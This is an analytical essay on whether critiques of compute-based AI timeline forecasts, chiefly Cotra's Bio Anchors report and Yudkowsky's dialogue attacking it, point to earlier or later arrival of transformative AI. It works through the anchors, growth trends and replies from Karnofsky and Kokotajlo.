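# Do critiques of compute-based AI forecasts imply longer or shorter timelines?

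## How compute-based forecasts produce a date, and how an objection can move it

A compute-based forecast estimates how much computation it would take to train a powerful AI system, and then the year in which somebody could afford that much. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The numbers run to thirty digits or more and are poorly known, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They are usually trying to date transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, though each forecaster defines it slightly differently.

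Most of the argument has been about one such forecast, Bio Anchors, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra defined the AI she was forecasting as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

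Those dates now look late, but forecasters still use the method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two well-known successors, Tom Davidson's takeoff model and the research group Epoch AI's GATE, set their compute requirement the way Cotra did. The original model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also sets a requirement in compute, though it works from the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the central estimates of compute-centric models in the 2030s, compared with 2047 in the latest large survey of AI researchers.

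Critics have said that compute-based forecasts leave out new ideas, data, experiments, or better algorithms. Some conclude that AI will come later than forecast and others that it will come sooner, occasionally from what sounds like the same complaint. To tell who is right about the direction, one needs some knowledge of how the date is calculated.

### The anchors

Cotra started from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires roughly once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten operations. That makes about 10^15 FLOP per second. Forecasters in the 1990s stopped at this estimate and expected human-level AI once a computer of that power became cheap, which put it somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that they had underestimated the compute needed to find the right program to run on such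 a computer. Training is the search for that program, and it takes far more compute than running the program once it is found.

No one knows how much more, so she made six guesses, each with its own biological or half-biological reasoning. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report, and the weights from Astral Codex Ten. (Epoch AI has the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round.)

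| Anchor | What stands in for the cost of training | Median with 2020 algorithms, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after a second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
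| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

At the low extreme, a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for the 10^9 seconds of growing up performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this anchor by about four orders of magnitude, partly because human-built things tend to fall short of natural ones, and partly because somebody should already have built the system if 10^24 FLOP were enough. At the high extreme, the evolution anchor multiplies about 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, which gives about 10^41 FLOP. The per-animal figure is the one for a nematode, because nematodes far outnumber other animals.

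Cotra put most of the weight on the three network anchors. She assumed a model that takes ten times as much compute to run as the brain, which implies something like 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. She then used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size and the data it needs, to estimate that training would take roughly 10^30 FLOP times the "horizon". The horizon is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Feedback is immediate when predicting the next word, but might take ten years when running a company. The estimate can change by up to nine orders of magnitude depending on whether the important tasks break down into short pieces with quick feedback, which was, and to some extent still is, a matter of judgment.

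The weighted anchors combine into a probability distribution for the compute requirement, meaning the training compute that transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020. The distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The remaining 10% of the weight goes to the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra called the weighting the most subjective part of the exercise. When she gave all six anchors equal weight, the median hardly moved, but the probability of transformative AI in the next five or ten years did change.

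### The three trends

Against the requirement Cotra set three trends that make a given training run easier to afford.

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude.
- The most that anyone will spend on a training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs by anchor.

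If a training run requires 10^33 FLOP, it would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars, in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. By 2040 the price of computation has halved eight times, which divides the cost by 256. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every two and a half years, they divide the cost by 256 again, to about $150 billion. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion by 2040, so the run becomes affordable around then. Bio Anchors repeats this calculation for its whole distribution of possible requirements, and the probability for any year is the share of those requirements that somebody could afford by then. The overall median is later, at 2052, because anchors with more than half of the total weight have medians above 10^33 FLOP.

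The year when a training run becomes affordable is only a proxy for the year when transformative AI arrives. Cotra told Filan this and gave reasons why the real date could be earlier or later. Epoch AI suggests treating the result as a soft upper bound, with the true date probably, but not certainly, earlier, because training a single huge model by brute force is an unusually wasteful way to get there. Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, took a similar view in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thought it almost certain that nobody would build transformative AI in the way Bio Anchors describes, but still found the framework useful for judging which dates would be surprising.

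### From a gap to a number of years

The three trends fold into a single quantity, effective compute: physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy gives the example that one FLOP spent with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. With this definition the requirement can stay fixed at its 2020 value while effective compute grows towards it. (Counting better algorithms both as growth in effective compute and as a fall in the requirement would count them twice.)

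If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait follows directly:

years = log(requirement / effective compute today) / log(yearly growth)

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes this last step as simple division, which is correct when working in logarithms. The number of years is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude the world covers each year. The trends in Bio Anchors eventually level off, but the formula is a good guide to its behavior for the first few decades.

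Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is nine orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable size, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the central anchors lie ten or eleven orders of magnitude above that. Closing the gap would take about 23 years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 8 years if it grows 12-fold. Both rates come from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025), which takes the lower from Davidson's original model and the higher from Epoch AI's measurements of recent progress. The lower rate also fits Cotra's assumptions from 2025 on. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41-fold a year, and the price of compute and the amount required each halve every 2.5 years, adding a factor of 1.32 each, for a total of about 2.5.

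Overestimating the compute requirement tenfold adds 2.5 years to the forecast if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and a little under one year if it grows 12-fold, however long the total wait is. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. Raising the rate from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year brings the date forward by more than 14 years. At the slower rate, lowering the requirement by between five and six orders of magnitude would have the same effect.

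So disputes about the brain change the forecast date less when growth is faster. The full 22 orders of magnitude of Cotra's distribution correspond to 55 years of progress at 2.5-fold growth a year and to 20 years at 12-fold. At these rates, showing that a biological estimate is off by a factor of a hundred moves the date by five years at most.

### Four kinds of objection

Critics have no agreed way to sort their objections, so this report groups them into the four kinds below to track whether they imply longer or shorter timelines. The direction given for each kind assumes that the forecast's other estimates stay the same.

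The simplest objection is that a parameter is wrong, which can move the date either way. Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, argued that hardware prices had lately been halving only every three to four years, and that Cotra had little reason to expect a return to 2.5 years. In the example with a gap of nine orders of magnitude, a hardware halving time of 3.5 years makes the date about two years later. Other objections imply an earlier date. Some technical reviewers thought that Cotra's horizons were too long, which makes the requirement too high. Cotra also gave less weight to the cheap anchors because somebody would already have spent the money if they were right, and people who expected AI within five years objected to this.

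The effect of a wrong parameter also depends on the year being forecast. With the spreadsheet open, Cotra told Filan that removing algorithmic progress would cut the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 20% to 12%, and the chance by 2100 to 60%. Letting spending double every year would raise the 2036 figure only to 25%. When Astral Codex Ten changed half a dozen inputs at once, some towards earlier dates and some towards later ones, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. The shift was limited because the changes partly cancelled, which errors need not do. Cotra considered algorithmic progress the least well understood of the three trends, and her forecast of it later turned out to be the furthest off.

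A different objection is that the forecast leaves out something necessary. Compute may be affordable in 2052, but training also takes data and, for many tasks, an environment in which the AI can practise and get feedback. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Bio Anchors for lay readers, adds researchers and experiments, and thinks the hardest part may be giving an AI a huge number of tries at something like scientific research. If transformative AI needs both the compute and the missing input, it arrives only when the later of the two is ready, so this objection can delay the date but can't bring it forward. Data that isn't ready until 2060 would move the date from 2052 to 2060, while data ready by 2040 would leave it unchanged.

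The forecast may also leave out another route to transformative AI. Many specialised systems together might transform the economy before anyone can train a single general one, a possibility that Cotra raised herself. Or researchers might borrow an idea from neuroscience and no longer need enormous amounts of trial and error. Transformative AI would then arrive by whichever route is faster, so an extra route can make the date earlier but not later. This assumes that all else stays fixed. A company that moved its best researchers and its chips to the new idea would slow down the old route, but the delay is small as long as the search takes few resources compared with the training runs.

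If two independent events each have a 50% chance of happening by 2035, the chance that both happen by then is 25%, and the chance that at least one does is 75%. A forecast of 50% by 2035 should therefore fall to 25% if the forecaster learns of another equally likely condition that must also be met, and rise to 75% if they learn of another equally likely route. Assuming independence exaggerates these shifts somewhat, because the same investment boom pays for chips, data and new ideas. If the two events always happened together, the forecast would stay at 50% in both cases. Between independence and perfect correlation, the forecast would move in the same direction but by less.

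Much of the confusion over whether an objection implies longer or shorter timelines comes from the word "breakthrough". If scaling up present methods will never be enough, transformative AI has to wait for a breakthrough. If scaling would eventually be enough, a breakthrough that reduced the compute needed could bring it sooner. Cotra told Filan that breakthroughs were not needed, but that their possibility was a reason to think her estimate conservative. Her analysis rests on the premise that some amount of compute within the biological range would be enough for researchers to work out the rest within a few years. She accepted that a reader who gives this premise a 10% chance would get at most a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from her model.

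A necessary breakthrough delays the date only if it takes longer to arrive than the compute. As Karnofsky points out, for Bio Anchors to be too early, the missing advance must be beyond what researchers can manage in the decades the forecast already allows. It seems this test can be applied to critics who think the date is too early or too late only if they say how long they expect the breakthrough to take, and many of them do not.

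A forecaster may also have allowed for factors the model leaves out. Cotra's spreadsheet gave a median of 2052 or 2053, which she rounded to 2050 after weighing reasons for an earlier date against reasons for a later one. A critic who argues that data will cause a delay is partly repeating a point she already counted, and needs to show a longer delay than she allowed for.

The last kind of objection is that the method is invalid and its output means nothing. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a Victorian who wants to know when people will travel through space, notices that the Moon does so, measures it, and extrapolates the size of ships until they are as big as the Moon. The resulting date is worthless, but that doesn't tell us whether it is too early or too late. An objection like this only removes a piece of evidence, and the forecaster falls back on other evidence, such as expert surveys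 or the record of past technologies, or on a plain guess. Giving up Bio Anchors therefore moves a reader's forecast toward their other evidence, which makes it earlier if that evidence points to the 2030s and later if it points to the next century.

Critics usually make more than one kind of objection. In his attack on the Bio Anchors report, for example, Yudkowsky claims that the method is worthless and also expects AI to arrive early, but that expectation needs a separate argument.

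### What more uncertainty does

Besides the hardware trend, Barnett criticised how Cotra handled uncertainty, an objection that people often take to favour later dates. Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but entered each of the three trends as a single number per year. The final distribution therefore left out uncertainty about the trends and was too narrow. Barnett had thought before 2020 that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and saw little in the report to change that.

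Widening a forecast's distribution can make both early and late arrival more likely without moving the median. For example, a normal distribution centred 22 years from now with a standard deviation of 8 years gives about a 7% chance of arrival within 10 years and the same chance of a wait longer than 34 years. Doubling the standard deviation to 16 years, with the same centre, raises both chances to about 23%. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that because more uncertainty makes early arrival more likely as well as late arrival, the post's case for uncertainty ought to raise one's credence in transformative AI by 2030.

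The normal distribution slightly overstates the effect, because with the larger standard deviation it puts about 8% of the probability on dates that have already passed without the event. Removing that part moves the median a year or two later, but the larger standard deviation still raises the chance within 10 years from about 6% to about 16%.

Uncertainty about the growth rate has an uneven effect on the forecast, because the wait is the gap divided by the growth rate. If progress is equally likely to cover 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of nine orders of magnitude takes 45, 22.5 or 15 years. Compared with the middle case, the slow case adds 22.5 years and the fast case removes only 7.5. Uncertainty of this sort makes the average wait longer without changing the median, and it also makes an early arrival more likely than the single best guess would suggest.

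The early tail of the forecast mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which had asked for Bio Anchors. Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold for its decisions was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. In the example above, a forecaster's probability rises from well below that threshold to above it solely because the forecaster admits to knowing less.

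## Yudkowsky's attack on the Bio Anchors report

The best-known attack on Bio Anchors is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in late 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In the dialogue, he debates a series of forecasters from 1988 to 2020, ending with a character called OpenPhil who defends Cotra's report. He wrote all the lines himself, so OpenPhil gives only the answers that Yudkowsky could think of.

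The dialogue is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine mind at least as capable as a human one. Yudkowsky ends up holding both that the Bio Anchors method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and that AGI will arrive earlier than Bio Anchors estimates. He doesn't separate these claims for most of the dialogue, until OpenPhil points out that they are in tension.

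### What the date depends on

The first opponent is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who compared computers with brains in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The Moravec character expects AI to match humans around 2010. He estimates from the workings of the retina that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and his graphs show supercomputers reaching that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008. He argues that even an error of three orders of magnitude amounts to only ten years of hardware progress.

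Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on how much compute is available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much compute it takes to build one at any given level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

compute available ≥ compute required, given what people know that year

Moravec can graph the available compute, but nobody can graph the growth of knowledge or how far each advance lowers the compute requirement. Yudkowsky thinks that not knowing just one of these is enough to make the predicted date worthless. He compares the problem to his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Someone who knew the joke was true would know that the danger was growing, but couldn't predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

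Bio Anchors does include a term for everything on Yudkowsky's list. Cotra's anchors supply the compute requirement for 2020, and she represents the growth of knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve that requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that the values she gives these terms carry no information. When OpenPhil mentions the halving time, he says he had been wondering which adjustable parameter let the report arrive at exactly 30 years.

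Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the dialogue, still thought it reasonable to focus mainly on compute, because over the history of AI compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working in the field by only a few. Another commenter objected that the number of researchers determines how fast algorithms improve, so slow growth in the workforce doesn't mean that algorithms have improved only a little.

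### Operations and watts

The forecasters in the dialogue take different quantities from biology, and each thinks that the previous one measured the wrong thing.

| Forecaster | Year | Quantity | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 10^13 operations per second to run a brain | Human-level AI around 2010 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | 2001 | 2 × 10^16 operations per second to run a brain | A $1,000 computer matches the brain in 2023 |
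| "Somebody on the Internet" | 2006 | About 10^43 operations for evolution to produce the brain | AGI is a long way off |
| OpenPhil | 2020 | Parameters and training examples for a brain-sized network | Median of 2050 |

Yudkowsky thinks they all make the same mistake. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless. He argues that brains and AIs use computation just as differently. In his view, comparing operations seems more sensible only because people know how brains and chips consume energy, but not how brains, or the first AGI, consume computation. He expects they would drop this comparison too if they learned the details.

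Karnofsky replied that December. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if its power use were only now approaching the brain's, if AIs had shown insect-like abilities at insect-like power, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought compute met similar conditions. This seems right, since scaling laws relate training compute to performance, while extra watts help only by powering extra compute. That is a reason to track compute, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much AGI needs, and the 20-watt argument still counts against such estimates.

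Yudkowsky is very confident that a sufficiently knowledgeable builder could make a human-level mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has time for only about 100 consecutive steps in a quick perceptual task, and it compensates by doing a huge number of operations in parallel. A fast serial processor can imitate a parallel one, but a parallel processor can't always imitate a fast serial one. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. One commenter disputed this, noting that cells copy DNA at close to the theoretical limit, and another replied that energy efficiency is different from computational efficiency. Whoever is right, the argument is about what someone could do with complete knowledge of how minds work, while a forecaster needs to know what people will be able to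 do with the knowledge they have in 2030 or 2050.

### Whether the trick never works

In his subtitle, Yudkowsky calls biological forecasting "the trick that never works", and he cites Charles Platt's half-serious law that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Bio Anchors fits the law exactly, since its draft appeared in 2020 and its median was 2050. Karnofsky thought the fit was weaker than it looked. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had used the report to reach medians of 15 years or less.

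The history is also less damning than the dialogue suggests. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented under the dialogue that Moravec had expected the necessary computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of large effects from AI sometime between those dates. Another reader found a passage in *Mind Children* that predicts human-equivalent machines in 40 years, in 2028. If that was his forecast, it is too early to say that it failed. Karnofsky went further and called the prediction impressive even if Moravec meant 2010 to 2020, as the dialogue claims, because he made it in 1988 about a technology that nobody had a roadmap for.

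In any case, we couldn't infer from a record of failed forecasts whether the next one will be too early or too late. If Moravec was wrong, his forecast was too early. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted in his 2022 review of the dispute that this makes Yudkowsky's task harder than it seems, because he has to argue that Bio Anchors will fail as its predecessors did, but by predicting AI too late.

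### The backtest

Yudkowsky also applies Cotra's assumption about algorithms to the past. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 2006 techniques and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI of 2021. They should also have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Someone limited to techniques from 2017 or earlier should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute.

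Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly false. In 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers, and they had no standard way to turn a lot more compute into better results. The 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because nobody knew how to get better predictions from one larger model.

In the dialogue he leaves OpenPhil's answer to this blank, saying he can't predict it. Cotra answered in the comments. She defined the compute requirement of a given year as the amount of compute that a team of good researchers, about the size of AlphaGo's, would buy if they had unlimited money and two to five years of dedicated work. The team may invent things along the way. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several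 years early with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios.

Cotra's definition makes the backtest much weaker, because it doesn't limit the researchers of 2006 to the techniques of 2006. It also makes her halving time hard to check against history, because nobody can measure what a hypothetical team would have invented.

In chess, whether hardware or algorithms contributed more to progress depends on the level of play chosen as the target. According to tests that Christiano described in the same comments, a modern chess program's algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore contributed more to reaching the 1995 level, but algorithms contributed more to reaching the 2015 level, because no realistic amount of compute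 would have brought the old programs up to it.

If AGI is like chess at the 2015 level, the backtest implies that algorithms are improving much faster than Cotra assumed, which suggests an earlier date. But the algorithms of 2020 may also be unable to reach AGI with any affordable amount of compute, in which case a forecast based on the compute they would need could be much too early. The same difficulty arises when OpenPhil asks Yudkowsky which way the report is wrong.

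### Which way the report is wrong

OpenPhil regards the estimate as a good median, equally likely to be too high or too low. Yudkowsky says this can't be right, and points to a 2006 estimate that re-running evolution would take 10^43 operations. He dismissed that figure as absurdly large at the time, even though he didn't know that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains today's networks, would turn out to need less computation. Re-running evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design a mind, and someone was bound to find a method that needed less computation once they had such an idea.

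Yudkowsky argues that researchers who find a better method usually still have the old one, so the cheapest known way to build AGI keeps getting cheaper. Researchers also look for cheaper and faster routes, and three decades leave room for several paradigm shifts. OpenPhil replies that the report already accounts for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answers that researchers will build AGI by some other method, which uses compute in a way Cotra hasn't described, rather than by making her imagined training run more efficient.

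This argument doesn't settle the direction of the error, because the ratchet lowers the true requirement without determining whether a particular estimate is above or below it. Suppose Cotra's central estimate were 10^34 FLOP and the true requirement were 10^40. Halving the requirement every two and a half years for thirty years would reduce it about 4,000-fold, to between 10^36 and 10^37, and her estimate would still be far too low.

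OpenPhil makes a similar point about Moravec. The ratchet also applied in 1988, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning, Moravec should have concluded that his estimate was too high and that AGI would come before 2010. Yudkowsky admits that he gives this criticism some weight, since he did reason this way as a teenager and owned a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". But he now thinks that people should have ignored Moravec's number altogether, and that the right answer in 1988 was "I don't know".

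OpenPhil then says that Moravec's figure was obviously too low because it left out the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky replies that this became obvious only after deep learning. In 1988, programmers wrote a chess program and it played chess, without an enormous training phase. He is probably right about what people could have known, but the example weakens his case for a predictable direction. Between 1988 and 2020, researchers learned a great deal about building AI, and biological estimates of the compute needed for AGI rose by many orders of magnitude.

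OpenPhil next asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky says no, because the calculation assumes that the architecture Cotra describes would work at all, and he thinks it probably wouldn't. He suspects that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would mostly level off not far beyond GPT-3.

OpenPhil's best argument in the dialogue is its reply to this, which asks Yudkowsky to choose between two positions. If the imagined training run would work, the report does give a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky can say that its dates are predictably too late, because people will first find a method that needs less compute. If the run might not work, AGI could need much more compute than the report allows, or ideas that nobody has yet. The report then gives no upper bound, and nobody can conclude from its method that the dates are too late.

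Yudkowsky writes that "there's some justice to that" and immediately revises his position. His revised view is that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, would provide very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own model of AI implies that the report's dates are too late.

### Whether the split works

The revised position is consistent. But an invalid method's dates could be too early or too late, so Yudkowsky needs evidence beyond the faults of Bio Anchors to show that AGI will come sooner.

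The more Yudkowsky convinces his readers that scaling up present methods won't work, the more evidence he needs that something else will work soon enough to support a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Suppose that Cotra's route, if it works, has a 50% chance of delivering AGI by 2050, and that a different method may independently deliver it by then. To reach an overall 50%, someone who is 80% sure that her route works needs to give the different method only a 17% chance. Someone who gives her route a 20% chance of working needs to give the different method 44%.

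Yudkowsky says little about when AGI will arrive. He guesses, with three question marks, that if AGI is built with gradient descent, it will probably arrive before 2040, because by then people would have found a better method. He admits that he knows far less about how fast knowledge accumulates than about what is possible in principle. He says he has never tried to force himself to name a median year, though his behavior seems to reveal one well before 2050. He also mentions the rapid progress visible in 2020 and says that the air was "filling up with AI smoke".

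Yudkowsky does offer one argument for earlier dates in OpenPhil's own terms. One could treat the compute used by evolution and the compute needed to run a single brain as two ends of a scale. In 1960, with no better idea available, the way to reach AGI with the least compute might have been to re-run evolution for 10^43 operations. Gradient descent has since moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude toward the single brain, and further knowledge should move it further. But Yudkowsky calls this a clever argument for people who insist on the error of anchoring on biology, and warns against using it to get a date. The argument also leaves out how fast the requirement falls, which the date depends on.

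The claim that the dates are too late therefore rests mostly on a private judgment. Humbali, a character Yudkowsky wrote to be wrong, says that doubt about that judgment should push a forecast back toward 2050, because a later and wider distribution is less confident. Yudkowsky answers that a forecast with a median of 50,000 years from now is wider still, yet it gives about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali himself finds overconfident. Being unsure of one's own view is no reason to move toward one particular rival, especially after rejecting the reasoning behind it. By the same reasoning, a reader who accepts everything Yudkowsky says against biological anchors but doesn't share his private model has lost a reason to expect AGI around 2050 without gaining a reason to expect it earlier.

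### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky thought that most of Yudkowsky's attack did not apply to Bio Anchors, because the report doesn't assume that transformative AI will come from scaled-up versions of today's networks. He quoted Cotra's discussion of other paths, where she wrote that by the time the route she modeled is affordable, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. The report is meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it, so a new paradigm before 2050 would not surprise Cotra.

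This commits Karnofsky to the option in OpenPhil's dilemma that Yudkowsky rejected. The bound holds only if something like Cotra's route would work, and Karnofsky accepted this. He thought that something not too far from the GPT architecture, with enough compute for a brute-force approach and decades of further innovation, was a strong contender, though he didn't think the exact GPT architecture would be enough. Yudkowsky had called the assumption tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky called a slightly modified version tentative and probably true. Once the two sides had cleared up what the report assumes, much of their remaining disagreement was about how likely that assumption was to be true.

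They also disagreed about how soon a new paradigm would come. Karnofsky pointed out that deep learning had been the main source of AI advances for nearly a decade. AI had changed paradigms more often before 2012, but he attributed this to slower progress in those years. He thought it odd to be confident that something else would dominate by 2040.

The report's estimates work as an upper bound on timelines only for later years. Cotra wrote that for a year like 2025, her model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI, since data, testing or regulation could delay it even if somebody could pay for the compute. For 2075, she expected the model to understate the chance, because by then people would probably have found a completely different path.

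A soft upper bound of 2050 would suggest a median somewhat earlier than 2050. But Cotra treated her figures as a rough central estimate, having adjusted toward later dates for other reasons, and Karnofsky's own median was around 2060. He explained such adjustments partly by a general burden of proof on anyone who predicts something so dramatic. That caution may be sensible, but it offsets the shift toward earlier dates that the bound seemed to imply. Yudkowsky could fairly complain that his opponents defended the number as an upper limit and then used it as a best guess when making plans.

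Karnofsky also conceded that Bio Anchors gives no positive argument to change the mind of someone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. This concession makes the dispute smaller than it looks. He valued the report mainly as a correction for people who assumed that transformative AI was nowhere near.

### Kokotajlo's shorter timeline

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, took the bound more seriously than the people who had commissioned it. He thought a brain-sized network would very probably be enough for transformative AI with either long-horizon or medium-horizon training. He therefore treated these anchors as soft upper bounds and concluded that a distribution centred on them gave dates that were too late. Yudkowsky also thought the dates were too late, but he rejected Kokotajlo's premise that brain-based estimates can usefully bound the compute required.

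Kokotajlo (2021) gives his reasons in a thought experiment from March 2021, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He imagines that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016 and asks what people could have built by the end of 2020. A project like GPT-3 would have had 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23, and 10^35 is roughly the median of Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement. He describes five projects that could have used this much compute.

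- OmegaStar is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. It learns tens of thousands of video games, and also learns to predict text and video.
- A language model called GPT-7, with 10^17 parameters, calls copies of itself to split up large tasks and check the results.
- Crystal Nights re-runs evolution in a simulated world that rewards intelligence. Cotra's evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature.
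- Skunkworks applies automated search to engineering, and tests the designs in more detailed simulations that use a million times as much compute as real ones did.
- Neuromorph simulates a human brain from an imperfect scan, at about 10^25 FLOP for each simulated year, and uses the remaining compute to try 10 billion variations.

Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that at least one of these, or something like them, would have led to transformative AI, and says he would give 99% if he ignored other people's opinions and unknown unknowns. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. Kokotajlo estimates that someone who answers 80% should have a median of around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra's.

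The size of that shift depends on where the extra probability goes. If the probability below 10^35 FLOP rises to 80% and is spread in the same proportions as in Cotra's distribution, the median moves to the point below which she had put 31%. If the extra probability all sits just under 10^35, the median hardly moves. An argument that 10^35 FLOP would be enough doesn't show whether 10^29 would be.

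The experiment is also more a way to draw out intuitions than a measurement. It is hard to say what 10 billion simulated brains could do, because nobody knows how such numbers relate to abilities. Kokotajlo later listed some ways he could be wrong, the first being that the scaling laws might stop holding. This is much the same as Yudkowsky's suspicion about GPT, and if it happened, the upper bound would no longer apply.

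Kokotajlo recalled in 2025 that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed each parameter to what he thought more plausible, and got a median of about 2030. Someone replied that if biological anchors can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, people should admit that they start from intuition and choose the parameters to fit. Kokotajlo granted that people often fit models to what they already believe, but said that working with this model had changed his mind. The exchange supports Yudkowsky's view that the anchors don't determine a date, and shows that someone can use the framework and still get dates about as early as Yudkowsky's.

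### How the claims have fared

Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, which seems wrong. He thought a brain-sized version might perform like the future GPT-4 he imagined, "but not much better". OpenAI released the real GPT-4 in 2023, and later models are far more capable. Astral Codex Ten judged in February 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that the improvement since 2020 had come from compute.

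In Yudkowsky's defence, nobody has run the exact test he described, a network of about 3 × 10^14 parameters trained with 2021 methods. Companies have also changed how they train and use models, and since 2024 they have gained a lot by letting models compute longer before answering. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a visible kink in the trend, but not the paradigm-breaking insight that Yudkowsky seemed to predict. Some might count it as a new paradigm, but it hasn't made training compute irrelevant. Karnofsky called it "probably true" that something close to the GPT design was a strong contender, and that judgment has held up better than Yudkowsky's "probably false".

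Yudkowsky named mixture-of-experts as an example of the kind of advance that could upset Cotra's calculation. The technique divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input, which saves computation. He said that he didn't expect it to succeed, and that he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had. Many leading models now use it. DeepSeek's V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Yudkowsky was right that researchers would find methods that need less computation, although he misjudged this one. But mixture-of-experts models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and a forecaster can count the savings as ordinary algorithmic progress.

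Astral Codex Ten gives Yudkowsky a mixed verdict on the larger question. By February 2026, no paradigm shift had made effective compute useless as a measure. But Alexander also reads the dialogue as saying that AI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would pay off soon or because researchers would find something better in the meantime. He writes that it turned out to be deep learning and calls the reasoning "basically on the mark".

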